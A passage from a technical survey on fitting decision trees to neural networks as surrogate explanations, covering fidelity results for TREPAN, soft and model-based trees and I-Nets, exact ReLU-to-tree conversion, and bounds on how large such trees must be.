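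The promoter tree agreed with the true labels (87.6%) more often than with its own network (85.7%). How much of the network's behaviour it captured becomes clearer from the network's mistakes. With only two labels, the tree and the network must agree wherever both are wrong, so the two error rates add up to the disagreement plus twice the share of cases that both get wrong. For promoters, that share is

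(9.4% + 12.4% − 14.3%) / 2 = 3.75%

The promoter network was wrong on 9.4% of cases, so the tree repeated only 40% of its mistakes. The trees repeated 58% of the network's mistakes for protein-coding DNA, 83% for the votes and 90% for heart disease. A biologist would have learned little from the promoter tree about why its network goes wrong, but a doctor could have learned a good deal from the heart-disease tree.

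Craven's thesis repeated the experiments with more examples per node (at least 10,000) and a higher limit on tests (31). Across six tasks, fidelity ranged from 89.1% for promoters to 96.8% for the votes. The promoter tree now repeated about 59% of its network's mistakes, but its tests were also longer. The average promoter tree had 11.7 tests with 105.5 conditions in total, or about nine per test. A test such as "at least four of these nine" is much harder to understand than "income above 30", so counting tests alone makes these trees look more readable than they are.

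Two other networks in the thesis show that label agreement can understate how well a tree matches a network. One controlled elevators in a simulated ten-storey building by deciding whether a car should stop or continue. A tree with four tests chose the same action about 90% of the time, and most of the disagreements came where the network gave the two actions nearly equal value. The other network predicted whether the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark would rise or fall. Fidelity reached about 80% with the first test and hardly improved as the tree grew to 31 tests. Craven attributes this to most of the network's predictions being close to zero, where tiny changes flip the label from "up" to "down". Trading on the tree's predictions would have earned nearly as much as trading on the network's.

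These networks are all small, and fidelity may be lower on deeper ones. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) found that, even for trees fitted around a single input, fidelity stalled or fell once the network had more than two or three hidden layers.

### Sampling new inputs at every leaf

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, kept TREPAN's central idea but modelled the inputs differently and returned to single-feature tests. They fitted a Gaussian mixture to the training data. This is a set of overlapping clusters, each with a bell curve for every feature. The mixture can represent some of the links between features. For example, one cluster might contain young applicants with short job histories and another might contain older applicants with long ones.

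The features are independent within each cluster, which makes it easy to sample inputs for a particular leaf. If the path to the leaf restricts each feature i to the range from sᵢ to tᵢ, the chance that an input from a given cluster lands there is the product, over all features, of

Φ((tᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ) − Φ((sᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ)

where μᵢ and σᵢ are the cluster's mean and standard deviation for the feature and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The algorithm multiplies this chance by the cluster's overall weight, picks a cluster in proportion to the result, and draws each feature from its bell curve cut off at sᵢ and tᵢ. Every sampled input reaches the leaf. An older method, born-again trees, samples from the whole distribution and throws away whatever does not reach the leaf. For a leaf that one input in a thousand reaches, that wastes 999 samples out of every 1,000.

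Bastani and colleagues prove that their tree converges to the "exact greedy tree" as the number of samples per leaf grows. This is the tree of a given size that CART's greedy procedure would build with unlimited data from the Gaussian mixture. The theorem addresses sampling error and does not guarantee that the exact greedy tree matches the network.

The greedy procedure can fail badly even on a small example. Suppose a network approves applicants whose income and debt are both high or both low, and refuses everyone else. Income and debt are unrelated, and each is high for half the applicants. A tree with four leaves can reproduce the network exactly. But any first split on income or debt leaves an even mix of approvals and refusals on both sides. Since no first test looks useful, the procedure stops with a single leaf that agrees with the network half the time. The theorem excludes exact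 ties like this one, but in a near-tie the first test still rests on an advantage too small to mean much. Vidal and Ferry point out that solvers which search for the best tree overall could use the network's labels instead of the true ones. This would avoid greedy splitting but require much more computation, and a small tree may still be too simple to match the network.

Bastani and colleagues compared their trees with CART trees on five tasks where the target was a neural network. Fidelity on the first three tasks below is an F1 score against the network's labels, where higher is better. On the last two, it is the mean squared difference from the network's output, where lower is better.

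| Task | Cases | Sampled tree | CART tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 569 | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Dermatology | 366 | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer | 97 | 0.842 | 0.820 |
| Car fuel economy | 398 | 2.37 | 2.59 |
| Student grades | 382 | 4.27 | 5.10 |

Sampling helped every time, but the gains were modest and the datasets small. A prostate test set has at most a few dozen patients, so one or two changed labels could account for the difference.

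The two main case studies used a random forest and a control policy, not neural networks. The random forest combined the votes of many decision trees to predict diabetes risk from medical records. The policy balanced a pole on a moving cart, and Bastani and colleagues computed it directly from a simplified model of the physics. The evidence on stability and readability comes from these two studies.

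Stability matters because people will read meaning into the particular tests a tree contains. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the diabetes forest and compared them in pairs, counting how often the same position held the same test. With 2,000 samples per leaf, 52% of the tests matched, compared with 22% for born-again trees. With 20,000 samples, 67% matched, compared with 25%. Even at the larger sample size, a third of the tests varied with the random sampling, so an analyst who ran the extraction twice could get somewhat different explanations of the same forest.

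In the readability study, 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning answered questions about a 31-node tree for the diabetes forest and about a rule list (a chain of if-else rules). They answered more accurately with the tree, although it was much larger. When a question required them to work out which rules applied to patients taking arthritis medication, 65% answered correctly with the rule list, and 91% answered the corresponding question correctly with the tree. This shows that trained readers can follow a tree of that size, but loan officers or nurses might find it harder.

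The diabetes tree predicted low risk for patients over 50 with high cholesterol if they also had certain unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who might have advised them on diabetes too. The effect was present in both the forest and the data. A hospital that used the forest to decide whom to help would have withdrawn help from patients who were benefiting from it.

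### Soft decision trees

Instead of sending each input down one branch, a soft decision tree sends it down both, with different probabilities. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, used such trees to copy networks that classify images. At each inner node i, the probability of taking the right branch is

pᵢ(x) = σ(β(x·wᵢ + bᵢ))

where x·wᵢ is a weighted sum of all the input's features, bᵢ is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The list of weights wᵢ is the node's filter. A larger β makes the choice more decisive. Because the test uses a weighted sum, the split is oblique, whereas CART's splits are axis-aligned, meaning that each tests one feature.

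The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the branch probabilities along its path, and every leaf ℓ holds a fixed set of class probabilities Q. If T is the set of probabilities that the tree should reproduce, training minimises

L(x) = −Σ P(ℓ|x) Σ T(k) ln Q(k|ℓ)

where the first sum runs over the leaves and the second over the classes. (Frosst and Hinton's printed formula has an extra logarithm that would make it undefined; this version follows their description in words.)

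Suppose a tree has a single test and two leaves. The first leaf gives a loan a 90% chance of approval, and the second gives it 20%. For one applicant, the test sends 70% of the probability to the first leaf, and the network predicts an 80% chance of approval. The first leaf's loss is −(0.8 ln 0.9 + 0.2 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.54 and the second's is about 1.33, so the total loss is 0.7 × 0.54 + 0.3 × 1.33 ≈ 0.78. Training can lower this total by sending more of the probability to the first leaf or by changing the leaves' probabilities. Small changes in the weights produce small changes in the loss, so gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, can adjust the whole tree at once.

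The tree could get stuck with a node that sent almost all inputs down one branch. Frosst and Hinton added a penalty for uneven use of the two branches and halved its strength at each level down, since an uneven split may be useful near the bottom of the tree.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the network classified 99.21% of test images correctly. A soft tree with eight levels of tests reached 94.45% when trained on the true labels and 96.76% when trained on a blend of those labels and the network's outputs. Distillation also raised accuracy from 78.63% to 80.60% on positions from the game Connect 4, and from 78.0% to 81.0% on recognising capital letters from numerical measurements. The result on letters was still far below the 95.9% of the group of networks that served as teacher.

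Frosst and Hinton report accuracy rather than fidelity, but the accuracies limit what the fidelity can be. On MNIST, the network misclassifies 0.79% of images and the distilled tree 3.24%. They can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so they agree on at least 96.0% of images. The tree trained on true labels is 4.8 points less accurate than the network, so it can agree with the network on at most 95.2%. Distillation therefore brought the tree closer to the network. For the capital letters, agreement is between 76.9% and 85.1%, which is too low to trust the tree as an explanation of the network.

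These trees are easier to read when the input is an image. The explanation for a single input is the list of filters along the most probable path. Each MNIST filter has 784 weights, one per pixel, so people can view it as a picture. In one tree, a filter that separates threes from eights responds to the two areas where extra strokes would turn a three into an eight. But that tree had only four levels, and the more accurate eight-level tree has 255 filters with about 200,000 weights in total. A filter for loan applications can't be viewed as a picture. It is a weighted sum of income, age, debt and every other feature, and a path of eight such sums is hardly easier to follow than a small network.

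Later work supports this. In *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026), a soft tree with more than 400 parameters classified 90.35% of test cases correctly, almost as many as a neural network and far more than trees with hard splits. But according to the paper, the soft tree offered little or no interpretability. Smaller soft trees are easier to read but harder to train. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) distilled a heating controller into soft trees with 3 to 31 tests and found that training all the tests together was unstable, because a change near the root alters which inputs the lower tests receive. Growing the tree step by step brought its performance closer to the controller's, provided it had enough tests. *Soft Decision Tree classifier* (Shamir,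 2025) provides open code that records and displays a soft tree's tests.

### Trees with a linear model in each leaf

Another way to make a tree more expressive is to keep its tests simple but put a linear model in each leaf. An ordinary tree can follow a slope only in steps, while a single leaf with a linear model can match it exactly. Statisticians call this a model-based tree. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) compares four ways of building one. All four fit a linear model to the target's outputs at each node, then look for a split that makes the linear models on either side fit better.

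- SLIM tries every feature and every threshold, fits a linear model to each side, and takes the split with the smallest squared error.
- GUIDE tests which feature best predicts whether the node's linear model is too high or too low, then looks for a threshold on that feature alone. It also tests pairs of features for interactions.
- MOB tests whether the linear model's coefficients drift as a feature's value changes, and searches for a threshold on the feature with the clearest drift.
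- CTree looks for the same kind of drift with a different statistical test, and uses a test to choose the threshold as well.

These trees do best when the target follows different linear rules in different groups. In one simulation, the effect of one feature took four values, depending on a yes-or-no feature and whether another feature was above its average. In the main setting, SLIM and GUIDE found the right groups and always built trees with four leaves. MOB and CTree mostly split on the wrong feature, needed many more leaves and still matched the target less well.

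They do less well when an effect changes gradually. Another simulation used x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₂x₃, where each feature lies between −1 and 1. The slope for x₂ is 4 + 3x₃, so it is different for every value of x₃. The product term accounts for 1 of the function's total variance of 6.67. A single linear model misses that term entirely, so its R² is 1 − 1/6.67 = 0.85. Splitting x₃ at zero leaves a quarter of the error, which raises R² to 0.96. Each further doubling of the number of leaves divides the error by four, so sixteen leaves should reach 0.9994. Herbinger and colleagues' results fit this closely. With a simple statistical model as the target, SLIM averaged 0.963 with about two leaves and 0.9993 with about sixteen.

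The last few hundredths are probably not worth having, because two leaves already capture most of the function and sixteen linear models with four coefficients each are a lot to compare. Herbinger and colleagues say that readability falls quickly as the number of regions grows, and for smooth interactions they suggest also trying models without splits. In that setting, MOB and CTree produced more stable trees than SLIM and GUIDE, at least when the trees were small.

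The targets in these experiments were statistical models and boosted trees trained on simulated data with three or four features. None was a neural network. Linear leaves should suit ReLU networks, which are made of linear pieces, but the boundaries between those pieces are usually oblique, and all four algorithms split on one feature at a time.

### Networks that output a tree

All of these methods need inputs to run the network on, and sometimes the data that would show which inputs are realistic cannot be shared. In *Explaining neural networks without access to training data*, Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2024) avoid querying the network. They train a second network, the I-Net, which takes the target network's weights as input and outputs a decision tree.

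The tree has a fixed depth, so a fixed list of numbers can describe it. For each test in the tree, the I-Net outputs a score and a threshold for every feature, and the tree uses the feature with the highest score. For each leaf, the I-Net outputs a probability. To train the I-Net, Marton and colleagues generated many artificial datasets, trained a small network on each, and adjusted the I-Net until its trees gave outputs close to those of the networks. The data behind each network are known during training, so the I-Net can learn to produce trees that match a network on the kind of data it was trained on. Once trained, the I-Net needs only a network's weights to produce a tree.

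Marton and colleagues compared I-Nets on eight real datasets with the alternative of querying the network on random inputs and fitting a tree to its outputs. They tried three ways of drawing the random inputs. The table gives fidelity on the real test data for I-Nets and for the best of the three random methods on each dataset.

| Dataset | Ordinary tree, I-Net | Ordinary tree, random inputs | Soft tree, I-Net | Soft tree, random inputs |
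|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic survival | 95.5% | 86.3% | 95.5% | 92.8% |
| Medical insurance | 82.7% | 90.8% | 77.4% | 91.2% |
| Breast cancer (original) | 97.1% | 83.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Breast cancer (diagnostic) | 80.4% | 56.4% | 94.6% | 97.5% |
| Heart disease | 73.3% | 85.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Cervical cancer | 84.7% | 71.9% | 85.9% | 58.4% |
| House loans | 100% | 96.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Credit card default | 75.8% | 74.8% | 83.3% | 75.4% |

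The I-Net's ordinary trees win on six of the eight datasets, but some of the wins are less impressive than they look. In a closer study of the credit card data, one tree fitted to random inputs predicted default for all but 7 of about 30,000 clients and agreed with the network on 25.3% of clients. The network must therefore have predicted default for about a quarter of them, so a surrogate that always predicted "no default" would have agreed with it about 74.7% of the time. The I-Net's tree agreed with it 75.8% of the time, about one point more. On cervical cancer, three I-Nets that differed in their training or type of tree all scored exactly 84.71%, which would happen if all their trees gave every patient the same label.

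The comparison shows how risky it is to build a tree from random inputs. One tree agreed with the network on 82.7% of the random inputs used to build it, but on just 25.3% of real clients. An analyst without real data would have seen only the higher figure.

### Tree extraction in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work on tree extraction concerns networks that control something, such as a game character or a power grid. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, fitted a tree to a network with two hidden layers of 256 units. The network relieves overloaded power lines in a simulated grid by changing how equipment connects at the substations, choosing from 219 actions. The tree had 100 leaves and was 18 levels deep. It chose the network's top-ranked action in 78.3% of test situations and one of the network's top three in 99.9%.

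Much of that agreement was easy to get. One of the tree's 100 leaves received 89.6% of the cases and always gave the same action. If the test situations were spread in the same way, the other 99 leaves handled only 10.4% of them and so added at most 10.4 points of agreement. Always giving the first leaf's action would then have matched the network at least 67.9% of the time.

A random forest of 100 trees agreed with the network 63.3% of the time, less often than the single tree did. Dmitruka and Freivalds think the training labels caused this. For each situation, they sampled three actions from the network's probabilities, so the same input could appear with conflicting labels, and the forest may have blended them. *MotherTree* (2026) also samples labels from a teacher's probabilities in its distillation baseline, because CART cannot learn from soft targets by gradient descent. Sampling preserves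 some information about the teacher's confidence but makes the data noisier.

The power-grid tree controlled the grid better than the network it was extracted from, keeping it running for the full three simulated weeks in 59 of 100 trials, against 37 for the network. It was much weaker as an explanation of the network. Dmitruka and Freivalds shuffled each input feature in turn to see which ones mattered. The network relied mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, while the tree relied mainly on which equipment was connected where. Reading the tree would therefore have misled an engineer about what the network responds to.

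Comparisons of performance can hide such differences. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) distilled eight controllers into trees with a size limit of 1,024 and compared each tree's reward with its network's. On several simple tasks the two were almost equal. On a simulated running robot the tree scored 5,023 and the network scored 8,898, while on one version of a moon-landing task the tree scored 233 and the network scored 149. A perfect copy would score the same as the network on average, so the tree's higher landing score is evidence against high fidelity, even though it makes the tree more useful.

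A tree can also match a network perfectly because the network's output barely varies. In *ReShap* (2026), the tree for an agent playing the video game Ms. Pac-Man is a single leaf, because the agent took the same action in all 173,506 recorded steps. The tree for a Road Runner agent is a single leaf for the same reason.

Outside control, recent fidelity scores vary with the task and the measure. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in HFpEF* fitted trees with three levels of tests to models that predict how much individual heart-failure patients benefit from a drug. Across four clinical trials, agreement ranged from 77.6% to 82.3% and R² from 0.54 to 0.67. With at most eight leaves, the trees are short enough to use at a bedside, but their answers differ from the model's for about one patient in five. *Privacy-preserving intrusion detection in IoT smart homes* used a random forest, which can't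 be read directly either, as a surrogate for a network that detects attacks on household devices. The forest agreed with the network on 92.4% of held-out cases, but its R² on the network's probabilities was only 0.70.

Some trees are extracted for software to analyse rather than for people to read. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) extracted one tree for each of several cooperating agents, so that software could check the agents' behaviour against formal requirements. Each tree had about 1,800 leaves at 15 levels and about 4,200 at 20. A program can check thousands of rules, so a tree's size matters much less here than how closely it agrees with the network. Other methods, such as the one in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025), convert a network into a tree that computes exactly the same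 function.

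## How large a tree must be to match a network

For any ReLU network, some decision tree gives exactly the same output on every input. Its splits are oblique, and each leaf holds an affine function (a weighted sum of the features plus a constant). The tree's size can double with every hidden unit. Trees that test one feature at a time are easier to read, but they must be enormous to match some very simple networks.

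### Why an exact tree exists

Once the activation pattern is fixed, nothing non-linear is left in a ReLU network, because each unit either passes its sum through or outputs zero. Take a network with one hidden layer, where W₁ and b₁ are the hidden layer's weights and constants and W₂ and b₂ are the output's. Let D be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Then

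output = W₂D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂DW₁)x + (W₂Db₁ + b₂)

While D is fixed, both brackets are constant, so the output is an affine function of x. Each further layer adds another pair of matrices to the product. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (Villani and McBurney, 2023) gives the general formula.

The inputs that share an activation pattern form a cell. A first-layer unit switches where its sum is zero, which is a straight line with two features and a flat surface (a hyperplane) with more. Within one first-layer cell, each second-layer unit receives an affine function of the input, so it also switches at a hyperplane, but a different one in each cell. Every cell therefore has flat boundaries and is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

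The tree tests the hidden units one at a time, layer by layer. The path to a node fixes which earlier units are on, so a single oblique test of the input shows whether the next unit is on. After the last unit, each leaf holds the affine function that the network computes in that cell. If the network is a classifier, a few more tests in each cell compare the output scores to find the highest.

The same construction works for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, because a convolution is also a weighted sum. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* gives the details. The conversion has to approximate smooth activation functions with straight pieces, so the tree is no longer exact, and every piece adds a branch. Networks that multiply activations together, such as the long short-term memory networks once standard for text, do not split into affine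 pieces.

### A conversion by hand

Suppose a bank's network receives an applicant's income x₁ and debt x₂, both in tens of thousands, and has two hidden units, one in each of two layers:

a = max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

b = max(2 − a, 0)

score = 1 − b

The bank approves the loan if the score is positive.

The root of the tree tests the first unit by checking whether x₁ − x₂ is above 0. If it isn't, a is 0, b is 2 and the score is −1. The second unit is on for all these applicants, so this branch needs no further tests and ends in a leaf labelled "refuse".

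If income exceeds debt, a equals x₁ − x₂, and the second unit is on when x₁ − x₂ is below 2. When it is off, the score is 1 and the leaf is labeled "approve". When it is on, the score is 1 − (2 − x₁ + x₂) = x₁ − x₂ − 1, which can be positive or negative, so this cell needs one more test to check whether x₁ − x₂ is above 1.

The finished tree has three tests and four leaves. For an applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 3.5, the network computes a = 1.5, b = 0.5 and a score of 0.5. The formula in the tree gives the same score, 5 − 3.5 − 1 = 0.5.

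Two units have four possible activation patterns, but only three occur here because the units cannot both be off. In *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020) convert a small network that detects when exactly one of two inputs is 1 into a tree, and one of its four patterns also requires contradictory conditions. Dropping such patterns makes the tree smaller without changing its output.

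The bank's decisions need only one test, whether x₁ − x₂ is above 1. The other two tests reproduce steps inside the network that do not affect any decision. An exact conversion can therefore be much larger than the smallest tree that makes the same decisions.

### How fast the exact tree grows

The converted tree has one level for each hidden unit, and each level can double the number of paths through the tree. A network with hidden layers of two and three units can therefore produce a tree with up to 2⁵ = 32 paths, and 30 hidden units can produce more than a billion.

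Geometry rules out many of these patterns when there are few inputs. If a layer has m units and the network has d inputs, the layer's m hyperplanes divide the input space into at most

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

cells, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k of m things. With two inputs and 32 units, this is 1 + 32 + 496 = 529. A second layer of 32 units can divide each of those cells into at most 529 again.

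| Inputs | Hidden layers | Possible patterns | Most cells allowed by the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | one of 32 units | 4.3 billion | 529 |
| 2 | two of 32 units | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 279,841 |
| 4 | two of 32 units | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1.7 billion |
| 32 or more | two of 32 units | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) use this bound to prove that the tree's size grows only polynomially with layer width if the numbers of inputs, layers and outputs stay the same. The exponent is the number of inputs times the number of hidden layers, so the bound grows exponentially with depth and is of little use for a network with dozens of inputs.

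Converting a tree into a network does not require a large increase in size. *Vanilla Gradient Descent for Oblique Decision Trees* (2024) writes an oblique tree as a ReLU network with exactly as many trainable weights as the tree has numbers in its tests. Kumano and Akutsu show that even a random forest of single-feature trees has an equivalent network of depth three, whose number of nodes grows only in proportion to the forest's. The network can also be far smaller than the tree. Lee and Jaakkola (2019) show in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* that M hidden units can encode an oblique tree with 2ᴹ leaves. This is possible because the same few weights determine the tests in every branch of the encoded tree, whereas an ordinary tree must store each test separately.

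### Exact trees in practice

Nguyen and colleagues used the EC-DT algorithm to build exact trees. Their networks had two hidden layers of five units, so at most 1,024 activation patterns were possible. For comparison, they used C5, a successor to C4.5, to fit trees with single-feature tests to the same networks' outputs. The table gives averages over many runs. The last two networks in the table steer a simulated sheepdog, one to collect stray sheep and the other to drive the flock.

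| Task | Rules in EC-DT tree | Leaves in C5 tree | C5 tree's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room occupancy | 13.5 | 2.5 | 99.95% |
| Points inside or outside a circle | 13.4 | 38.7 | 97.5% |
| Balance scale | 20.4 | 19.0 | 84.6% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 109.9 | 86.4 | 84.9% |
| Sheepdog, collecting | 232 | 791 | 94.2% |
| Sheepdog, driving | 282 | 1,098 | 92.7% |

The EC-DT trees matched their networks on every test input, but Nguyen and colleagues pruned them, so the full conversions may have been larger. On the sheepdog tasks, the single-feature trees were three to four times as large as the exact trees and still differed from the networks on 6% to 7% of situations.

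Nguyen and colleagues also tried a compromise, Extended C-Net, which fits a C5 tree to the activations of the last hidden layer and then translates the tree's tests into weighted sums of the inputs. On the collecting task, the resulting tree had 137 rules and matched the network 99.5% of the time. On the driving task, it had 347 rules, more than the exact tree, and matched the network 98.3% of the time.

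The exact driving tree has 282 rules. Each rule has about nine conditions, and each condition tests a weighted sum of the inputs. The network has four inputs, two layers of five units and four outputs, with only 79 weights and constants in total. The tree is therefore probably no easier to understand than the network.

Nguyen and colleagues print two rules for deciding from a pixel's colour whether it shows human skin. The rule from a C5 tree has three conditions: blue above 92, green at most 157 and red above 231. The EC-DT rule has eleven, and the first is

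−0.47 × blue + 1.51 × green + 0.04 × red > −5.23

They suggest drawing such rules as regions on a colour chart, which works for three features but not for thirty. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* also concedes that exact trees may be too complex to understand, and uses the trees to calculate how much each feature matters.

Conversion time is another limit. EC-DT took 2 seconds to convert a network with 10 hidden units, 34 minutes with 20 and 24 days with 30. The time grew about a thousandfold for every ten units added, as expected if each unit doubles the work. Extracting only the rule that applies to one input took a few milliseconds.

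Chang and colleagues avoid some of this work by checking whether any input can reach a branch before they create it. They converted controllers for two standard simulated tasks, driving an underpowered car up a hill and balancing a pole on a cart, and each conversion took less than a minute. The smallest controller had a single hidden unit and became a tree with three leaves. They wanted to prove properties of the controllers, for example that the car always reaches the top in time. Software did this faster with the trees than with the networks, by up to 21 times for the car and up to twice for the pole.

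### The cost of a slanted boundary

A tree with axis-aligned splits and a fixed output in each leaf can only approximate a slanted boundary with a staircase.

Suppose two features x₁ and x₂ are spread evenly over the unit square, and a network outputs "yes" when x₁ + x₂ is above 1. One oblique split reproduces the network exactly. A tree with single-feature tests can approximate it by cutting the square into k vertical strips of width 1/k, then splitting each strip horizontally at the height where the boundary crosses the strip's middle. Each strip has two leaves, so the tree has 2k leaves.

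In each strip, the tree and the network disagree on two small triangles between the horizontal cut and the slanted boundary. Each triangle is 1/(2k) wide and 1/(2k) high, so the two together have an area of 1/(4k²). Over all k strips, the disagreement is

k × 1/(4k²) = 1/(4k)

Reaching 99% agreement requires k = 25, or 50 leaves, and reaching 99.9% requires 500 leaves. These counts are for one particular construction and do not prove that every axis-aligned tree needs as many leaves. But no finite number of leaves makes the match exact.

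The number of leaves needed rises quickly with the number of features involved. Suppose a network on the unit cube outputs "yes" when x₃ is above the average of x₁ and x₂. The same construction needs k² columns with two leaves each, and a similar calculation gives a disagreement of 1/(6k). Reaching 99% agreement takes 17² = 289 columns, or 578 leaves, although a single oblique split still matches the network exactly.

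### Parity, where small trees barely beat guessing

For some functions, it is possible to prove that no small axis-aligned tree comes close. The parity of n bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. If all 2ⁿ inputs are equally likely, a tree with L leaves that tests one bit at a time agrees with parity on at most

1/2 + L/2ⁿ⁺¹

of them.

To prove this, consider a leaf whose path leaves at least one bit untested. The inputs that reach it come in pairs that differ only in that bit. Flipping one bit always changes the parity, so each pair contains one input with parity 0 and one with parity 1. The leaf gives both inputs the same output, so it is right on exactly half its inputs.

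A leaf can be right on more than half of the inputs that reach it only if its path tests all n bits. Then exactly one input reaches the leaf, and being right on it is a gain of half an input over the one-half rule. A tree with L leaves therefore gains at most L/2 inputs, so it is right on at most 2ⁿ/2 + L/2 inputs. Dividing by 2ⁿ gives the bound.

With 20 bits, a tree with 1,000 leaves can agree with the network on at most about 50.05% of inputs. A tree that always gives the same answer scores 50%. Exact agreement requires all 2²⁰ leaves, just over a million.

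Yet a ReLU network can compute the parity of 20 bits with only 20 hidden units in one layer. Let s be the number of bits that are 1. The function

max(s, 0) − 2 max(s − 1, 0) + 2 max(s − 2, 0) − …

continued up to s − 19, equals 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on as s goes from 0 to 20. Each term is one hidden unit.

The difficulty comes from testing the bits one at a time. An oblique tree can test whether s is above a threshold, so it needs only 21 leaves, one for each value of s. TREPAN's m-of-n tests would work equally well, because "at least m of these 20 bits are 1" is a test of s. Vidal and Ferry mention another remedy, the decision diagram, which is a tree whose branches can merge again. A diagram for parity only has to distinguish an odd number of ones so far from an even number, so it needs one test for the first bit and two for each later bit, or 39 in all.

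### Why real data can be kinder

The staircase and parity calculations assume that all possible inputs are equally likely. Real inputs usually occupy a small part of the space. If people will use the surrogate only on similar inputs, it only has to match the network there.

If no real input lies within a vertical distance of 0.1 of the slanted boundary on the unit square, a staircase with five steps and ten leaves makes no mistakes on real inputs. Likewise, if 17 of the 20 bits never change in practice, a tree only has to test the other three, and eight leaves reproduce the parity exactly.

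In the circle task, by contrast, Nguyen and colleagues drew every point from a band around the boundary, where a staircase approximation is inaccurate. The band covers about 26% of the square that contains it. If the C5 tree made no mistakes elsewhere, its agreement would rise from 97.5% in the band to about 99.3% over the whole square.

The network may also have learned a simple function, even if its units allow many activation patterns. The room-occupancy networks could have had up to 1,024 patterns, but C5 trees with two or three leaves agreed with them on 99.95% of test cases. When Nguyen and colleagues plotted these data along the two directions of greatest variation, a straight line nearly separated the classes. The particle-physics networks had the same architecture, but C5 trees with 86 leaves agreed with them on only 85% of cases. The number of hidden units is therefore a poor guide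 to how large a surrogate tree must be. A better guide is how quickly fidelity on new inputs rises as one fits larger trees.

### Finding the best tree and checking that it is exact

A surrogate tree may also be larger than necessary because greedy algorithms such as CART do not always find the smallest one. Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest proved in 1976 that constructing a tree that needs the fewest tests on average is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

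Oblique splits make the search much harder. Tests on single features can divide 1,000 inputs with 10 features in at most 10,000 ways. Tests on weighted sums can divide them in more than 10²³ ways, according to a formula that Lee and Jaakkola quote. In 2019 they reported that methods for finding the best oblique tree did not scale to trees more than about four levels deep.

NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and many practical cases are easier. Vidal and Ferry report that better algorithms and hardware have made leading solvers for one broad class of such problems between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. Some methods for finding optimal trees describe the whole tree with yes-or-no variables, such as whether a given node tests a given feature, and use a general solver to search for the best values. Others solve the problem for small groups of inputs, store the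 results for reuse, and discard any partial tree that cannot beat the best one found so far. SPLIT, a method from 2025, searches exhaustively near the root and uses greedy splits near the leaves, which gives nearly optimal trees in much less time.

Several surveyed studies found that optimal trees were a few percentage points more accurate on new data than greedy ones. Fidelity could improve by a similar amount when the labels come from a network. That gain would be worth having in a tree that people will read, because it doesn't require a larger tree. But better search cannot avoid the parity bound, which applies to every tree with single-feature tests.

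Checking whether a given tree matches a network on every input is also hard, even if the tree has only one leaf. To see why, take a logical formula made of clauses such as "A or not B or C", where each variable is 0 or 1. The hidden unit

max(B − A − C, 0)

is 1 if this clause is false and 0 if it is true. Build a network with one such unit for every clause, and let it answer "yes" when all the units are 0. It then answers "yes" exactly when the whole formula is true.

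This network is equivalent to a tree whose only leaf outputs "no" if and only if no combination of values makes the formula true. Deciding whether such a combination exists is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem, so a fast equivalence test for all networks would also solve satisfiability quickly. A single input on which the tree and the network differ disproves equivalence. If sampling finds no such input, proving that none exists can take a search whose length grows exponentially with the size of the network.

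## Surrogates for one region of the input

A surrogate tree that has to match a network everywhere may need millions of leaves, but a weighted sum of the features can be enough near a single input. Take the two-unit bank network converted by hand above, with amounts in tens of thousands. For an applicant with an income of 50,000 and a debt of 35,000, the network's score is income minus debt minus 1. This formula remains exact if the applicant's income rises by up to 5,000 or falls by up to 15,000, but fails beyond that range. At an income of 80,000, it gives 3.5, while the network's score has levelled off at 1.

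Every ReLU network is piecewise linear, so a linear surrogate can match the network's raw score exactly if its neighbourhood lies inside one piece. In a large network, the pieces may be so small that any neighbourhood wide enough to be useful spans many of them, and the surrogate can then only approximate the score.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose a network with one input x computes x³ − 3x, and an analyst wants to explain its output at x = 0. The curve rises to a peak at x = −1, falls until x = 1 and then rises again. At 0 it is falling, with a slope of −3. The analyst samples inputs evenly between −w and w and fits a line by least squares. The slope of the line is

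0.6w² − 3

and the root-mean-square difference between the line and the network is about 0.15w³.

| w | Slope of the line | R² | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.85 | 0.999 | 0.02 |
| 1 | −2.40 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| 2 | −0.60 | 0.25 | 1.21 |
| 3 | +2.40 | 0.51 | 4.08 |
| 4 | +6.60 | 0.71 | 9.68 |

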